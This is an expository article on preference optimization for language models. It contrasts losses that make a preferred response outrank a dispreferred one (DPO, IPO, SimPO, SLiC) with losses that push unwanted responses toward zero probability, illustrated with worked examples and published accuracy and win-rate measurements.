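# Rejecting versus outranking: two goals for preference optimization of language models

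## Preference training and the two goals

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. It usually comes late in development, after the developer has trained the model to predict text and fine-tuned it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, both studied in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), went through SFT, then a preference stage, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some developers skip the preference stage, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a text for practitioners, describes as common for reasoning and agent work with checkable answers.

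A developer who judges that A is better than C may want the model to produce A more often than C, which is called outranking, or to practically stop producing C, which is called rejecting. A model can meet one goal without the other because it has a fixed amount of probability to spread over an enormous number of responses, and a comparison covers only two of them.

### The probability of a whole response

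A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens of the response so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and these are the probabilities of the next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of its token probabilities, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write it:

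π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here π stands for the model. If "No" has probability .5 as the first token, a full stop has .4 after it, and the marker that ends the response has .9 after that, the response "No." has probability .5 × .4 × .9 = .18. Longer responses have far smaller probabilities, and even an excellent response of a hundred tokens can have a probability of about two in ten billion, which is the result if each token has probability .8. This is why researchers mostly work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

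At every step the next-token probabilities sum to one, so the probabilities of a partial response's continuations add up to its own probability. The probabilities of all finished responses therefore sum to one, unless the model gives some probability to sequences that never end. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) proves that many popular model families give no probability to such sequences. So when training lowers the probability of one response, the probability of others must rise by the same total amount.

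### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻. Usually, the developer samples two responses from the model after SFT and asks a rater, either a person or another AI model, to pick one. A pair is on-policy if its responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere.

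Preference training uses comparisons, even though scores would carry more information, because people are bad at scoring. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two answers is more accurate.

To get from choices to something a computer can optimize, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference:

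P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards each have a .5 chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a .73 chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a .95 chance. Adding 100 to every reward for a prompt changes none of these predictions. A pair of bad responses can therefore produce the same preference data as a pair of good ones, so the label "dispreferred" doesn't show whether a response was bad.

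### Reward with a KL penalty

The older way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), and then trains the language model to earn a high reward without straying far from where it began. The starting point is the reference model π₀, a frozen copy from before preference training. The objective is to maximize

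average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses sampled from the current model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

The penalty matters a great deal. Without it, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best policy puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward (an extreme form of mode collapse), and it does so even if the reward is a perfect measure of what people want. With the penalty, the objective has an exact solution:

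π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof consists of moving the reward into the logarithm inside the KL term, which turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the model being trained, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

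Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probability they had under the reference model, and a response that had zero probability still has zero probability after the update. The reward doesn't have to come from human preferences. The same solution holds when a program checks answers for correctness, as the derivation in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) makes explicit.

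### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula round. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it runs over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, direct preference optimization or DPO, which needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training:

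DPO loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs. The bracketed term is the margin, measured relative to the reference model. The margin starts at zero, where the loss is log 2 (about 0.693), and the loss falls as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) sets out three ways training can increase the margin: it can raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the dispreferred one, as most people picture it; raise both, the preferred one by a larger factor; or lower both, the dispreferred one by a larger factor. When preferred responses lose probability while the loss improves, researchers call it likelihood displacement. Multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves the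 loss unchanged. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, states the general rule for losses of this family, which is that adding a constant to every response's score leaves every margin unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't determine both probabilities, a problem *C2-DPO* (2025) describes as having two unknowns and only one equation.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives the ratio of y⁺ to y⁻ that perfect optimization would produce. If a share α of raters prefers y⁺, the final ratio is the reference model's ratio times (α / (1 − α)) to the power 1/β. If the raters are unanimous, the ratio is infinite. Most data sets record only one rater's verdict or the majority's for each pair, so the loss treats nearly every preference as unanimous.

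### Outranking, rejecting, and rejecting all but the preferred

Outranking is the goal of making the preferred response, y⁺, more probable than the dispreferred response, y⁻, whatever their absolute probabilities. Chen and colleagues measure it as ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model makes y⁺ at least as probable as y⁻. They distinguish this from reward accuracy, which measures only whether the ratio of y⁺'s probability to y⁻'s is higher than it was in the reference model. If y⁺ goes from .10 to .15 while y⁻ goes from .60 to .45, the ratio doubles and the DPO loss falls, but y⁻ is still three times as probable as y⁺.

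Rejecting is the goal that responses marked as bad have a probability close to zero. Korbak and colleagues describe a pure case, a dialogue system that must never curse. Its ideal distribution gives zero to every string with a curse in it and lets all other strings keep their probabilities relative to one another. Here the mark belongs to the response itself, with no partner involved. (Since any long response has a tiny probability anyway, the goal is only interesting for bad responses taken together, as a kind.)

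Rejecting all but the preferred is stricter: every response other than the preferred one should lose probability, including good ones that nobody compared.

Papers mostly use the terms relative and absolute likelihood. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use them to distinguish DPO, which adjusts the likelihoods of responses relative to each other, from their own loss, which constrains each response's likelihood individually. Even this absolute likelihood is measured as a ratio to the likelihood under the reference model. "Rejecting" a response is a stronger condition, since it means giving the response a probability near zero.

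### Four responses and one comparison

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. A and B are equally good answers, C is a poor one, and D is harmful. A rater has preferred A to C, but nobody has compared B or D with any other response. The table gives the reference model's probabilities and three distributions that training might produce.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | A:C ratio | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
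|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | .40 | .20 | .30 | .10 | 1.33 | .693 |
| Outranks, with D dominant | .02 | .01 | .01 | .96 | 2 | .673 |
| Rejects C and D | .60 | .39 | .005 | .005 | 120 | .493 |
| Rejects all but A | .99 | .004 | .003 | .003 | 330 | .455 |

The D-dominant distribution is disastrous because the model gives the harmful response 96 times in 100. Yet it also outranks, improves the A:C ratio by half, and has a lower loss than the start. The other two distributions have lower losses still, but harder optimization would not rule out a D-dominant one. If A is .0396, B is .0003, C is .0001 and D stays at .96, the A:C ratio is 396 and the loss is .448, which is lower than any in the table.

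Using many raters instead of one does not help either. If 51 in 100 prefer A, the ideal A:C ratio at β = 0.1 is 4/3 × (51/49)¹⁰, or about 1.99, and the D-dominant distribution (ratio 2) matches it almost exactly.

This is consistent with DPO's derivation from an objective that penalizes moving away from the reference model, because every distribution is the exact optimum of that objective for *some* reward. For the D-dominant distribution, the formula gives rewards of −.30 for A and B, −.34 for C and +.23 for D. These rewards match the rater's preference for A over C, and nothing in the data contradicts ranking D highest. With a sensible reward, say 1 for A and B, 0 for C and −1 for D, the penalized optimum at β = 0.5 would be about .62, .31, .06 and .003, with A still twice as likely as B. A reward model trained on the same single comparison would also have no data on B or D, though RLHF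 at least applies its penalty to the model's own outputs.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that the pairs share no responses, that the reference model gives every response some probability, and that the model in training can set each response's probability freely. The DPO loss then reaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the dispreferred responses go to zero and those of the preferred responses stay above zero, however small. The remaining probability can go to any responses, even almost entirely to ones outside the data. A larger β slows the approach to such a solution but does not change where it ends.

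An earlier example by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, has three responses. The reference model splits its probability equally between the two compared responses, and an optimum of the DPO loss puts .9 on the third. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that the third response starts at zero and that the DPO learning process keeps it there. The objection is correct for that example. (A similar three-response example in *Preference learning made easy* (2025) also starts its worst response at zero.) But it doesn't apply to D, which starts at .10, and a softmax over finite scores gives every response some probability. The objection does show that training may not reach a given optimum of the loss. Whether it moves toward D depends on the path it takes through the network's parameters.

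Someone who asks once will see almost no difference between the two forms of rejecting. The distribution that rejects C and D yields a good response 99% of the time, and the one that rejects all but A does so 99.4% of the time. Someone who wants a second suggestion will notice the difference, because B, which is as good as A, rises in probability from .20 to .39 in the first distribution but falls to .004 in the second.

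The DPO loss neither rewards nor penalizes probability on B. The A-only distribution has a lower loss in the table only because its A:C ratio is higher. Moving .004 of probability from C to B in the distribution that rejects C and D lowers that distribution's loss to .434, below that of the A-only distribution. To reject C and D while sparing B, a training method needs information that D is harmful and B is fine, which a single comparison of A and C does not provide.

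If raters also compared A with B and C with D, and the data recorded the share who chose each response, the ratio between any two of the four responses' probabilities would have a target. Because the probabilities sum to one, these ratios would set a target for the whole distribution. No data set can do this for a real model, which has more possible responses than any list of pairs could cover. The probabilities of responses outside the pairs therefore depend on how the network generalizes from the responses in them.

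## Losses that ask for a correct ordering, and whether they produce one

DPO is one of several losses that depend on a preference pair only through the difference between the log-probabilities of y⁺ and y⁻. Razin and colleagues write these losses as a single function of that difference, and assume only that the function decreases as the difference grows from its starting value. Minimizing such a loss should make y⁺ outrank y⁻, but many models still give y⁻ the higher probability after training, partly because of how the losses work and partly because responses differ in length.

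### A ratio without a level

Multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves the difference between their logarithms, and so the DPO loss, unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. The gradient of the loss explains why training doesn't reverse a fall in both probabilities:

gradient = −β × σ(−βm) × [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

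Here m is the margin relative to the reference model, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's parameters. The weight σ(−βm) starts at 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as the margin grows, so a loss with a large margin has almost no effect on either response, even if both have become very improbable. Guo and colleagues point out that the responses in the data start out far more probable than meaningless strings, so their probabilities can fall a long way.

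This is puzzling at first, because DPO comes from an objective that has a single solution. Guo and colleagues resolve the puzzle by rewriting the loss for an idealized case, in which raters compare all pairs of responses from some distribution μ. The rewritten loss has the same gradient and consists of two terms:

−β × average of [s(y) × log π(y)] + ½ × average of KL(fair coin ‖ coin that lands heads with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

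The score s(y) is the chance that y beats a random response from μ, minus ½. The term containing it raises responses that usually win and lowers those that usually lose. In the coin term, r is the reward that DPO implies, β log(π / π₀), and no preference labels appear. If μ covers every possible response, the coin term is zero only when π equals π₀, so it ties each response to its reference probability. With a finite data set, however, DPO in effect computes the coin term only on the recorded pairs, where it depends on nothing but the ratio within each pair. (Approximating the full term is one way to restore an absolute level.)

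### Where the gradient vanishes

The losses differ in how far apart they drive y⁺ and y⁻. SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, uses a hinge:

SLiC hinge = max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x))

The slope of the loss is constant until y⁺ is e^δ times as probable as y⁻ (2.7 times if δ is 1), and zero after that. SLiC-HF, the version for human feedback, adds a supervised term that directly raises the probability of y⁺, so the full loss depends on that probability as well as on the ratio.

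IPO, or identity preference optimization, has a finite target for a different reason. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from a general objective: maximize some increasing function of the probability that a response is preferred, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. If that function is the log-odds, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the objective is the one behind RLHF and DPO. But log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty, and the reward can then overwhelm the KL penalty, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains. IPO uses the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the resulting loss:

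IPO loss = (m − 1/(2τ))²

With τ = 0.1, IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 5, where the probability ratio of y⁺ to y⁻ is about 148 times the reference model's. The loss rises again beyond that point, so training reduces larger margins. The margin depends only on the ratio, however, and *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO keeps this ratio near its reference value without keeping either probability near its own.

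Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and divide each log-probability by the response's length in tokens, |y|:

SimPO loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

Meng and colleagues found that without the division by length, training favoured longer text of lower quality. The constant γ is a target for the difference, but when the difference reaches γ, the weight on the gradient is still .5, and it approaches zero only as the difference grows further. With β = 2 and γ = 1, which are in the range Meng and colleagues recommend, a difference of γ means that the average token of y⁺ is about 1.65 times as probable as that of y⁻ (by geometric mean). If both responses are 100 tokens long, y⁺ is then e⁵⁰ times as probable as y⁻. As γ increased, the quality of the output first rose and then fell.

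SimPO also leaves the absolute level of the probabilities open, since multiplying every token's probability by the same factor doesn't change the loss. It defines a correct order differently, by comparing average log-probability per token. Suppose y⁺ has 200 tokens of probability .8 each and y⁻ has 50 tokens of probability .7 each. SimPO ranks y⁺ higher, even though y⁻ is about 400 billion times more probable as a whole response.

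Gaikwad sorted 33 preference methods by their algebraic form and put these four losses in four different classes. The table assumes one pair with one label.

| Loss | What it compares | Where the gradient vanishes | Does y⁺ outrank y⁻ as a whole response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC hinge | Log-probabilities | At a difference of δ or more | Yes, once the hinge is zero |
| IPO | Log-probabilities relative to the reference model | At a margin of exactly 1/(2τ) | At the target, only if the reference model favoured y⁻ by less than a factor of e^(1/(2τ)) |
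| SimPO | Average log-probability per token | Nowhere | Not necessarily, if the lengths differ |
| DPO | Log-probabilities relative to the reference model | Nowhere | Only once the margin exceeds the reference model's bias toward y⁻ |

### The exact optimum and one-sided labels

DPO does have a finite target if raters disagree. Suppose a share α of them prefers y⁺. The average loss on the pair is then

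−α log σ(βm) − (1 − α) log σ(−βm)

Its derivative with respect to m is zero when σ(βm) = α, which means βm = log(α / (1 − α)). Since m is the logarithm of the model's ratio divided by the reference model's ratio, the optimum is

π*(y⁺ | x) / π*(y⁻ | x) = [π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

This is the formula quoted earlier from Chen and colleagues, who show that it also holds for RLHF if the reward model is perfect. The KL-penalized solution multiplies the reference ratio by exp((r⁺ − r⁻)/β), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r⁺ − r⁻) equals α / (1 − α).

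The same calculation for IPO gives a target margin of (2α − 1)/(2τ). The two targets are close together when raters are nearly split and far apart when they almost agree:

| Share preferring y⁺ | DPO target margin, β = 0.1 | IPO target margin, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

When each pair has only one label, nearly every pair is in the bottom row. But one person's verdict is a poor estimate of what everyone prefers, as Chen and colleagues warn.

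The preferred response's probability cannot exceed one, so raising it can increase the ratio by only a finite factor. For a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, that factor is at most about five billion. If the response's probability rose to one and the probability of y⁻ stayed the same, the DPO loss at β = 0.1 would be 0.10. Reducing the loss further would require lowering the probability of y⁻, which can get arbitrarily close to zero.

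In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) plot the DPO loss for a reference model that gives y⁺ a probability of .4 and y⁻ a probability of .1. The loss is lowest where y⁻ is near zero, almost regardless of y⁺. With β = 0.1, raising y⁺ to .9 and leaving y⁻ alone would lower the loss from .693 to .653. Cutting y⁺ to .04 and y⁻ to .0001 would lower it to .489, even though y⁺ would lose nine-tenths of its probability.

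Cho and colleagues also point out that the derivative of the loss with respect to the probability of y⁻ contains the factor 1/π(y⁻ | x), which grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. But training updates the network's parameters, and in the gradient with respect to those, the log-probabilities of y⁺ and y⁻ have equal weight. So although the loss permits a solution in which the probability of y⁻ falls to zero and that of y⁺ also falls, the factor doesn't prove that training will find it.

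With one-sided labels, a loss for outranking therefore becomes a loss for rejecting whichever response lost the comparison, even if that response is good. Suppose answers A and B are equally good. If a single rater compares them and happens to pick A, B is infinitely less probable than A at the optimum. If many raters split evenly, the ratio of A's probability to B's at the optimum is the same as in the reference model.

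### Correct relative to the reference model, wrong in fact

DPO compares probabilities relative to the reference model, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also notes, so it can order a pair correctly by that measure while y⁻ remains the more probable response.

Chen and colleagues calculate how low the DPO loss on a pair must be for the trained model to order the pair correctly. Let c be the logarithm of the ratio of the reference model's probability for y⁻ to its probability for y⁺, so that c is positive when the reference model has the order wrong. The trained model has the order right if and only if its loss is at most −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, this threshold is .644 for c = 1, .313 for c = 10 and .007 for c = 50. Under IPO, a model with a loss of exactly zero still has the order wrong if c is greater than 1/(2τ).

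Such values of c are not unusual. In one of the hardest pairs that Chen and colleagues found, a user thanks the assistant for advice on VPN services. The preferred response is a long paragraph on how to compare providers, and the dispreferred one is "You're welcome." The reference model's c for this pair was 457.6. At β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ for the model to rank the preferred response higher. After training, the loss averaged 3.05 over three runs. Every pair starts at 0.693, so training had, if anything, moved this pair in the wrong direction.

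DPO's gradient also weakens before it has corrected pairs that the reference model misorders. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) call this problem underfitting in *AMaPO*. Suppose the reference model favours y⁻ by a factor of e³⁰ and training has improved the ratio by a factor of e²⁰. At β = 0.1, the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, while y⁻ is still about 22,000 times as probable as y⁺. A pair that started in the right order gets the same weight after the same improvement, although its order needs no correction.

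All this assumes that the model can set every response's probability freely. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example where it can't. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model has a single parameter θ that makes their probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0 all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. In one experiment DPO set θ to 0.40, which gives probabilities of .47, .21 and .32. The best response became the least likely, and the average reward fell to about .9. With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO set θ to −0.43, which made the best response the most likely and raised the average reward to 1.17.

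The difference comes from how often each comparison occurs in the data. Comparisons between the responses with rewards 1 and 0 push θ up, and comparisons involving the best response push it down, so θ rises if the first kind is common enough. A real network has billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so changing one response's probability also changes the probabilities of others.

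### What Chen and colleagues measured

In 2024 Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, on 1,000 examples from each of several preference data sets. Four of the models had gone through preference training: Llama 2 7B Chat, Tulu 2 7B DPO, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT. On the test split of HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons by crowdworkers, these four put about 46% of pairs in the right order. DPO had barely changed the accuracy of Tulu 2, which went from 46.7% to 46.1%, or Zephyr, which went from 46.2% to 46.5%. When Chen and colleagues divided log-probabilities by length, the four models ranked 51–53% of pairs correctly.

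Most such models score below 60%, according to the paper's summary, but the four models scored 75–80% on a synthetic data set of instructions. Scores on UltraFeedback were only 1–4%, but a model had to put all four responses to a prompt in the right order, which random guessing achieves 4% of the time. Only the developers knew which preference data many of the models were trained on, so some of the low scores may just show that preferences learned from one data set did not carry over to another.

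Chen and colleagues also computed the ideal accuracy, which a perfectly optimized model would reach, for pairs with votes from four raters in the AlpacaFarm data set. They used five values of β from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the measured accuracy and the median ideal accuracy.

| Model | Length-normalized: measured / ideal | Whole response: measured / ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% / 98% | 42% / 99% |
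| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% / 97% | 42% / 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% / 73% | 40% / 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% / 97% | 40% / 99% |

The gaps run from 19 to 59 percentage points. The largest, which are for whole responses, are hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, even a unanimous preference would change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by a factor of only two (Chen and colleagues replaced unanimity with 99.9% to keep the ratio finite). Yet the lowest ideal accuracy they report for Zephyr is 90%, while its SFT version ordered 41.5% of the pairs correctly. To account for that increase, about half of all pairs would need probabilities within a factor of two of each other, which is unlikely for all but very short responses.

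In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tracked individual pairs while training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. The loss fell mainly because the margin widened on pairs already in the right order. Accuracy on the training data improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. This is stronger evidence than the survey of open models because the model had trained on these pairs.

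Much of the poor accuracy on whole responses comes from length. Raters usually prefer the longer response, and longer responses have lower probabilities, so a model can do worse than chance. It's doubtful that anyone should want to reverse the model's order in such cases. A developer who wants the model to give advice on VPN services would accept any of billions of helpful paragraphs. Together they can be far more probable than "You're welcome." even though each is far less probable. Dividing by length makes the comparison fairer, but, as Chen and colleagues note, nobody knows how to sample from the length-normalized probabilities, so they don't describe what the model will produce.

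### Later measurements

Meng and colleagues found much the same thing with Mistral 7B and the newer Llama 3 8B. After DPO, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO, which optimizes this average directly, ranked held-out pairs more accurately.

Deng and colleagues compared DPO and SimPO with their own method, AMaPO, which gives more weight to pairs in the wrong order. They trained on UltraFeedback and measured both ranking accuracy on it and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo judges the model's answers against its own. (The win rates below correct for length.)

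| Starting model | DPO: accuracy / win rate | SimPO: accuracy / win rate | AMaPO: accuracy / win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 64.7 / 18.2 | 78.1 / 22.0 | 77.3 / 26.4 |
| Mistral 7B Base | 69.7 / 15.1 | 78.0 / 21.5 | 79.3 / 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79.2 / 40.3 | 84.5 / 44.7 | 84.0 / 46.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 82.2 / 26.8 | 81.4 / 32.1 | 82.9 / 34.5 |

These accuracies are far higher than those from 2024, but they may not measure the same thing. Deng and colleagues define accuracy by the probability of the whole response, then treat the sign of each method's own score as an equivalent measure. For SimPO, the two measures can disagree whenever the responses differ in length.

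On RM-Bench, which tests models on pairs of responses that differ subtly in quality, DPO models averaged 53–56% accuracy. Their probabilities mostly followed style, since they ordered about 90% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, but only 13–19% when it had the worse style.

*FocalPO* (2025) suggests that correcting more pairs doesn't make a better model. In its experiments, giving extra weight to wrongly ordered pairs did worse than DPO, while favouring correctly ordered ones did better. AMaPO favours wrongly ordered pairs and also beats DPO. These results don't directly contradict each other, because *FocalPO* defines the correct order relative to the reference model, while AMaPO uses the model's own average log-probabilities. *FocalPO* also used a much larger exponent when favouring wrongly ordered pairs (1) than when favouring correctly ordered ones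 (0.05), so it didn't compare the two at equal strength.

DPO models are also mediocre judges of pairs when responses are ranked by their probability relative to the reference model. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, compared the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B with a separate reward model built on the same base model. The reward model was consistently more accurate.

### Win rate as the measure

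The obvious alternative to ranking accuracy is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to an opponent's. During DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, Chen and colleagues saw the two measures rise together at first. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept improving while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still declining. The table from Deng and colleagues shows smaller mismatches between the two measures. With Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, SimPO has a lower accuracy than DPO but a higher win rate.

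*Preference learning made easy* argues that win rate is the only measure that preference data alone can justify. The argument assumes that a measure must meet two conditions. First, if a model and its opponent each always give one fixed response, the model's score must increase with the probability that a rater prefers its response. Second, if a model behaves like one model half the time and like another the other half, its score must be the average of theirs, and the same rule must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. The paper proves that only win rates meet both conditions, counting as win rates the variants that apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging. Ranking accuracy violates the second condition because it counts all pairs of responses equally, even if the model would almost never produce either response.

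The four earlier responses A, B, C and D show which part of the argument is correct. Suppose their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −1, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the opponent is the reference model.

| Distribution | Ranking accuracy on A and C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 50.0% |
| Outranks, with D dominant | 100% | 21.6% |
| Rejects C and D | 100% | 60.4% |
| Rejects all but A | 100% | 60.6% |

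Ranking accuracy is perfect throughout, but the D-dominant distribution has a low win rate. It also has a lower DPO loss than the starting distribution, so the loss can fall while the win rate collapses. *Preference learning made easy* attributes this failure to the use of fixed pairs, but adds that sampling new pairs from the current model would not fully fix it, because the DPO loss still wouldn't be an average of preference probabilities.

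But the win rate is almost the same for the last two distributions, and slightly higher for the one that has nearly eliminated B. This follows from the mixing condition. Moving probability from one response to an equally good one can't change an average, so a model that produces one good answer can score as well as a model that produces a thousand. Anyone who cares about variety therefore has a reason to reject the premise.

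*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) tested a loss of this kind by training models on human-written responses, with more weight on those that people preferred. The margin on held-out pairs increased for all four combinations of model and data set. At the strongest weighting, the models also gave held-out human responses less probability than models trained with equal weights did.

Win rate is also insensitive to rare harm. If D falls from one response in a hundred to one in a thousand and A increases by the same amount, the win rate in the example rises by less than half a percentage point. A transformed win rate could penalize D more heavily, but the preference data don't determine which transformation to use. A developer whose goal is rejecting would do better to measure directly how often the model produces D.

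A good measure is not necessarily a good training objective. *Preference learning made easy* trained Pythia 2.8B directly on several forms of win rate, using a fixed judge model as the source of true preferences. On HH-RLHF, the trained models beat the starting model 34% to 70% of the time, depending on the settings. Giving the training procedure access to the true preferences didn't reliably help. The final training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did, so the paper concluded that the main obstacle was the difficulty of the optimization.

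## Losses that push unwanted responses down

A developer whose goal is rejecting must choose which responses to push down, because nobody can list every bad one. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls it unrealistic to find a data set that includes all harmful information. Developers instead target dispreferred responses in preference data, outputs that an automatic checker marks as wrong, or everything except the preferred response.

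Dispreferred responses are easy to get, but some of them are good. A program can check each response on its own, but only for flaws it can recognize, such as a wrong final answer in mathematics or a repeated phrase. Supervised fine-tuning already rejects everything except the preferred response, and it requires no negative examples.

### Likelihood training rejects every alternative

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes −log π(y⁺ | x). Only the preferred response appears in this loss, but raising its probability takes probability from the alternatives. Suppose the model has one score for each of the four earlier responses and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A step of training on A then changes the scores in proportion to

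1 − π(A | x) for A, and −π(y | x) for every other response y

With starting probabilities of .40, .20, .30 and .10 and a step size of 1, the scores of A, B, C and D change by +.60, −.20, −.30 and −.10. The new probabilities are about .60, .14, .18 and .08. B loses a third of its probability although it is as good as A, while the harmful D loses only a quarter, because the downward push depends on how likely a response is and not on how bad it is. The loss is lowest when A has a probability of one, so minimizing it is the strictest form of rejecting all but the preferred.

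The probability of an alternative response need not fall steadily. If one alternative starts with nearly all the probability, training lowers it so sharply that unlikely alternatives can temporarily become more likely. If the data contain several good answers to the same prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the data for that prompt, so training rejects only responses outside the data.

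In a real model, which generates one token at a time, this kind of rejection is also shallow. Suppose the preferred response begins with "No" and a harmful one with "Sure". Training on the preferred response lowers the probability of "Sure" as the first token, but it doesn't include the text that would follow "Sure", so it affects the probability of that text only indirectly. This may be why *Emergent Alignment* (2026) could not steer models away from misaligned answers during fine-tuning with likelihood training alone, and needed a DPO term with misaligned answers as the dispreferred responses.

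### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a term that lowers chosen tokens directly. If xₜ is the correct next token, the loss at that position is

−log π(xₜ | earlier tokens) − α × sum of log(1 − π(c | earlier tokens)) over all unwanted tokens c

The second term is zero when the unwanted tokens have no probability, and α sets its strength. If the four responses were single tokens, with A correct, C unwanted and α = 1, the scores of A, B, C and D would change by +.77, −.11, −.60 and −.06. Compared with likelihood training, the loss pushes C down twice as hard and B and D only about half as hard. If C had a probability above .5, the scores of B and D would rise. The term therefore moves training away from rejecting every response except the preferred one and toward rejecting C, although it weakens the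 push on D by the same proportion as the push on B.

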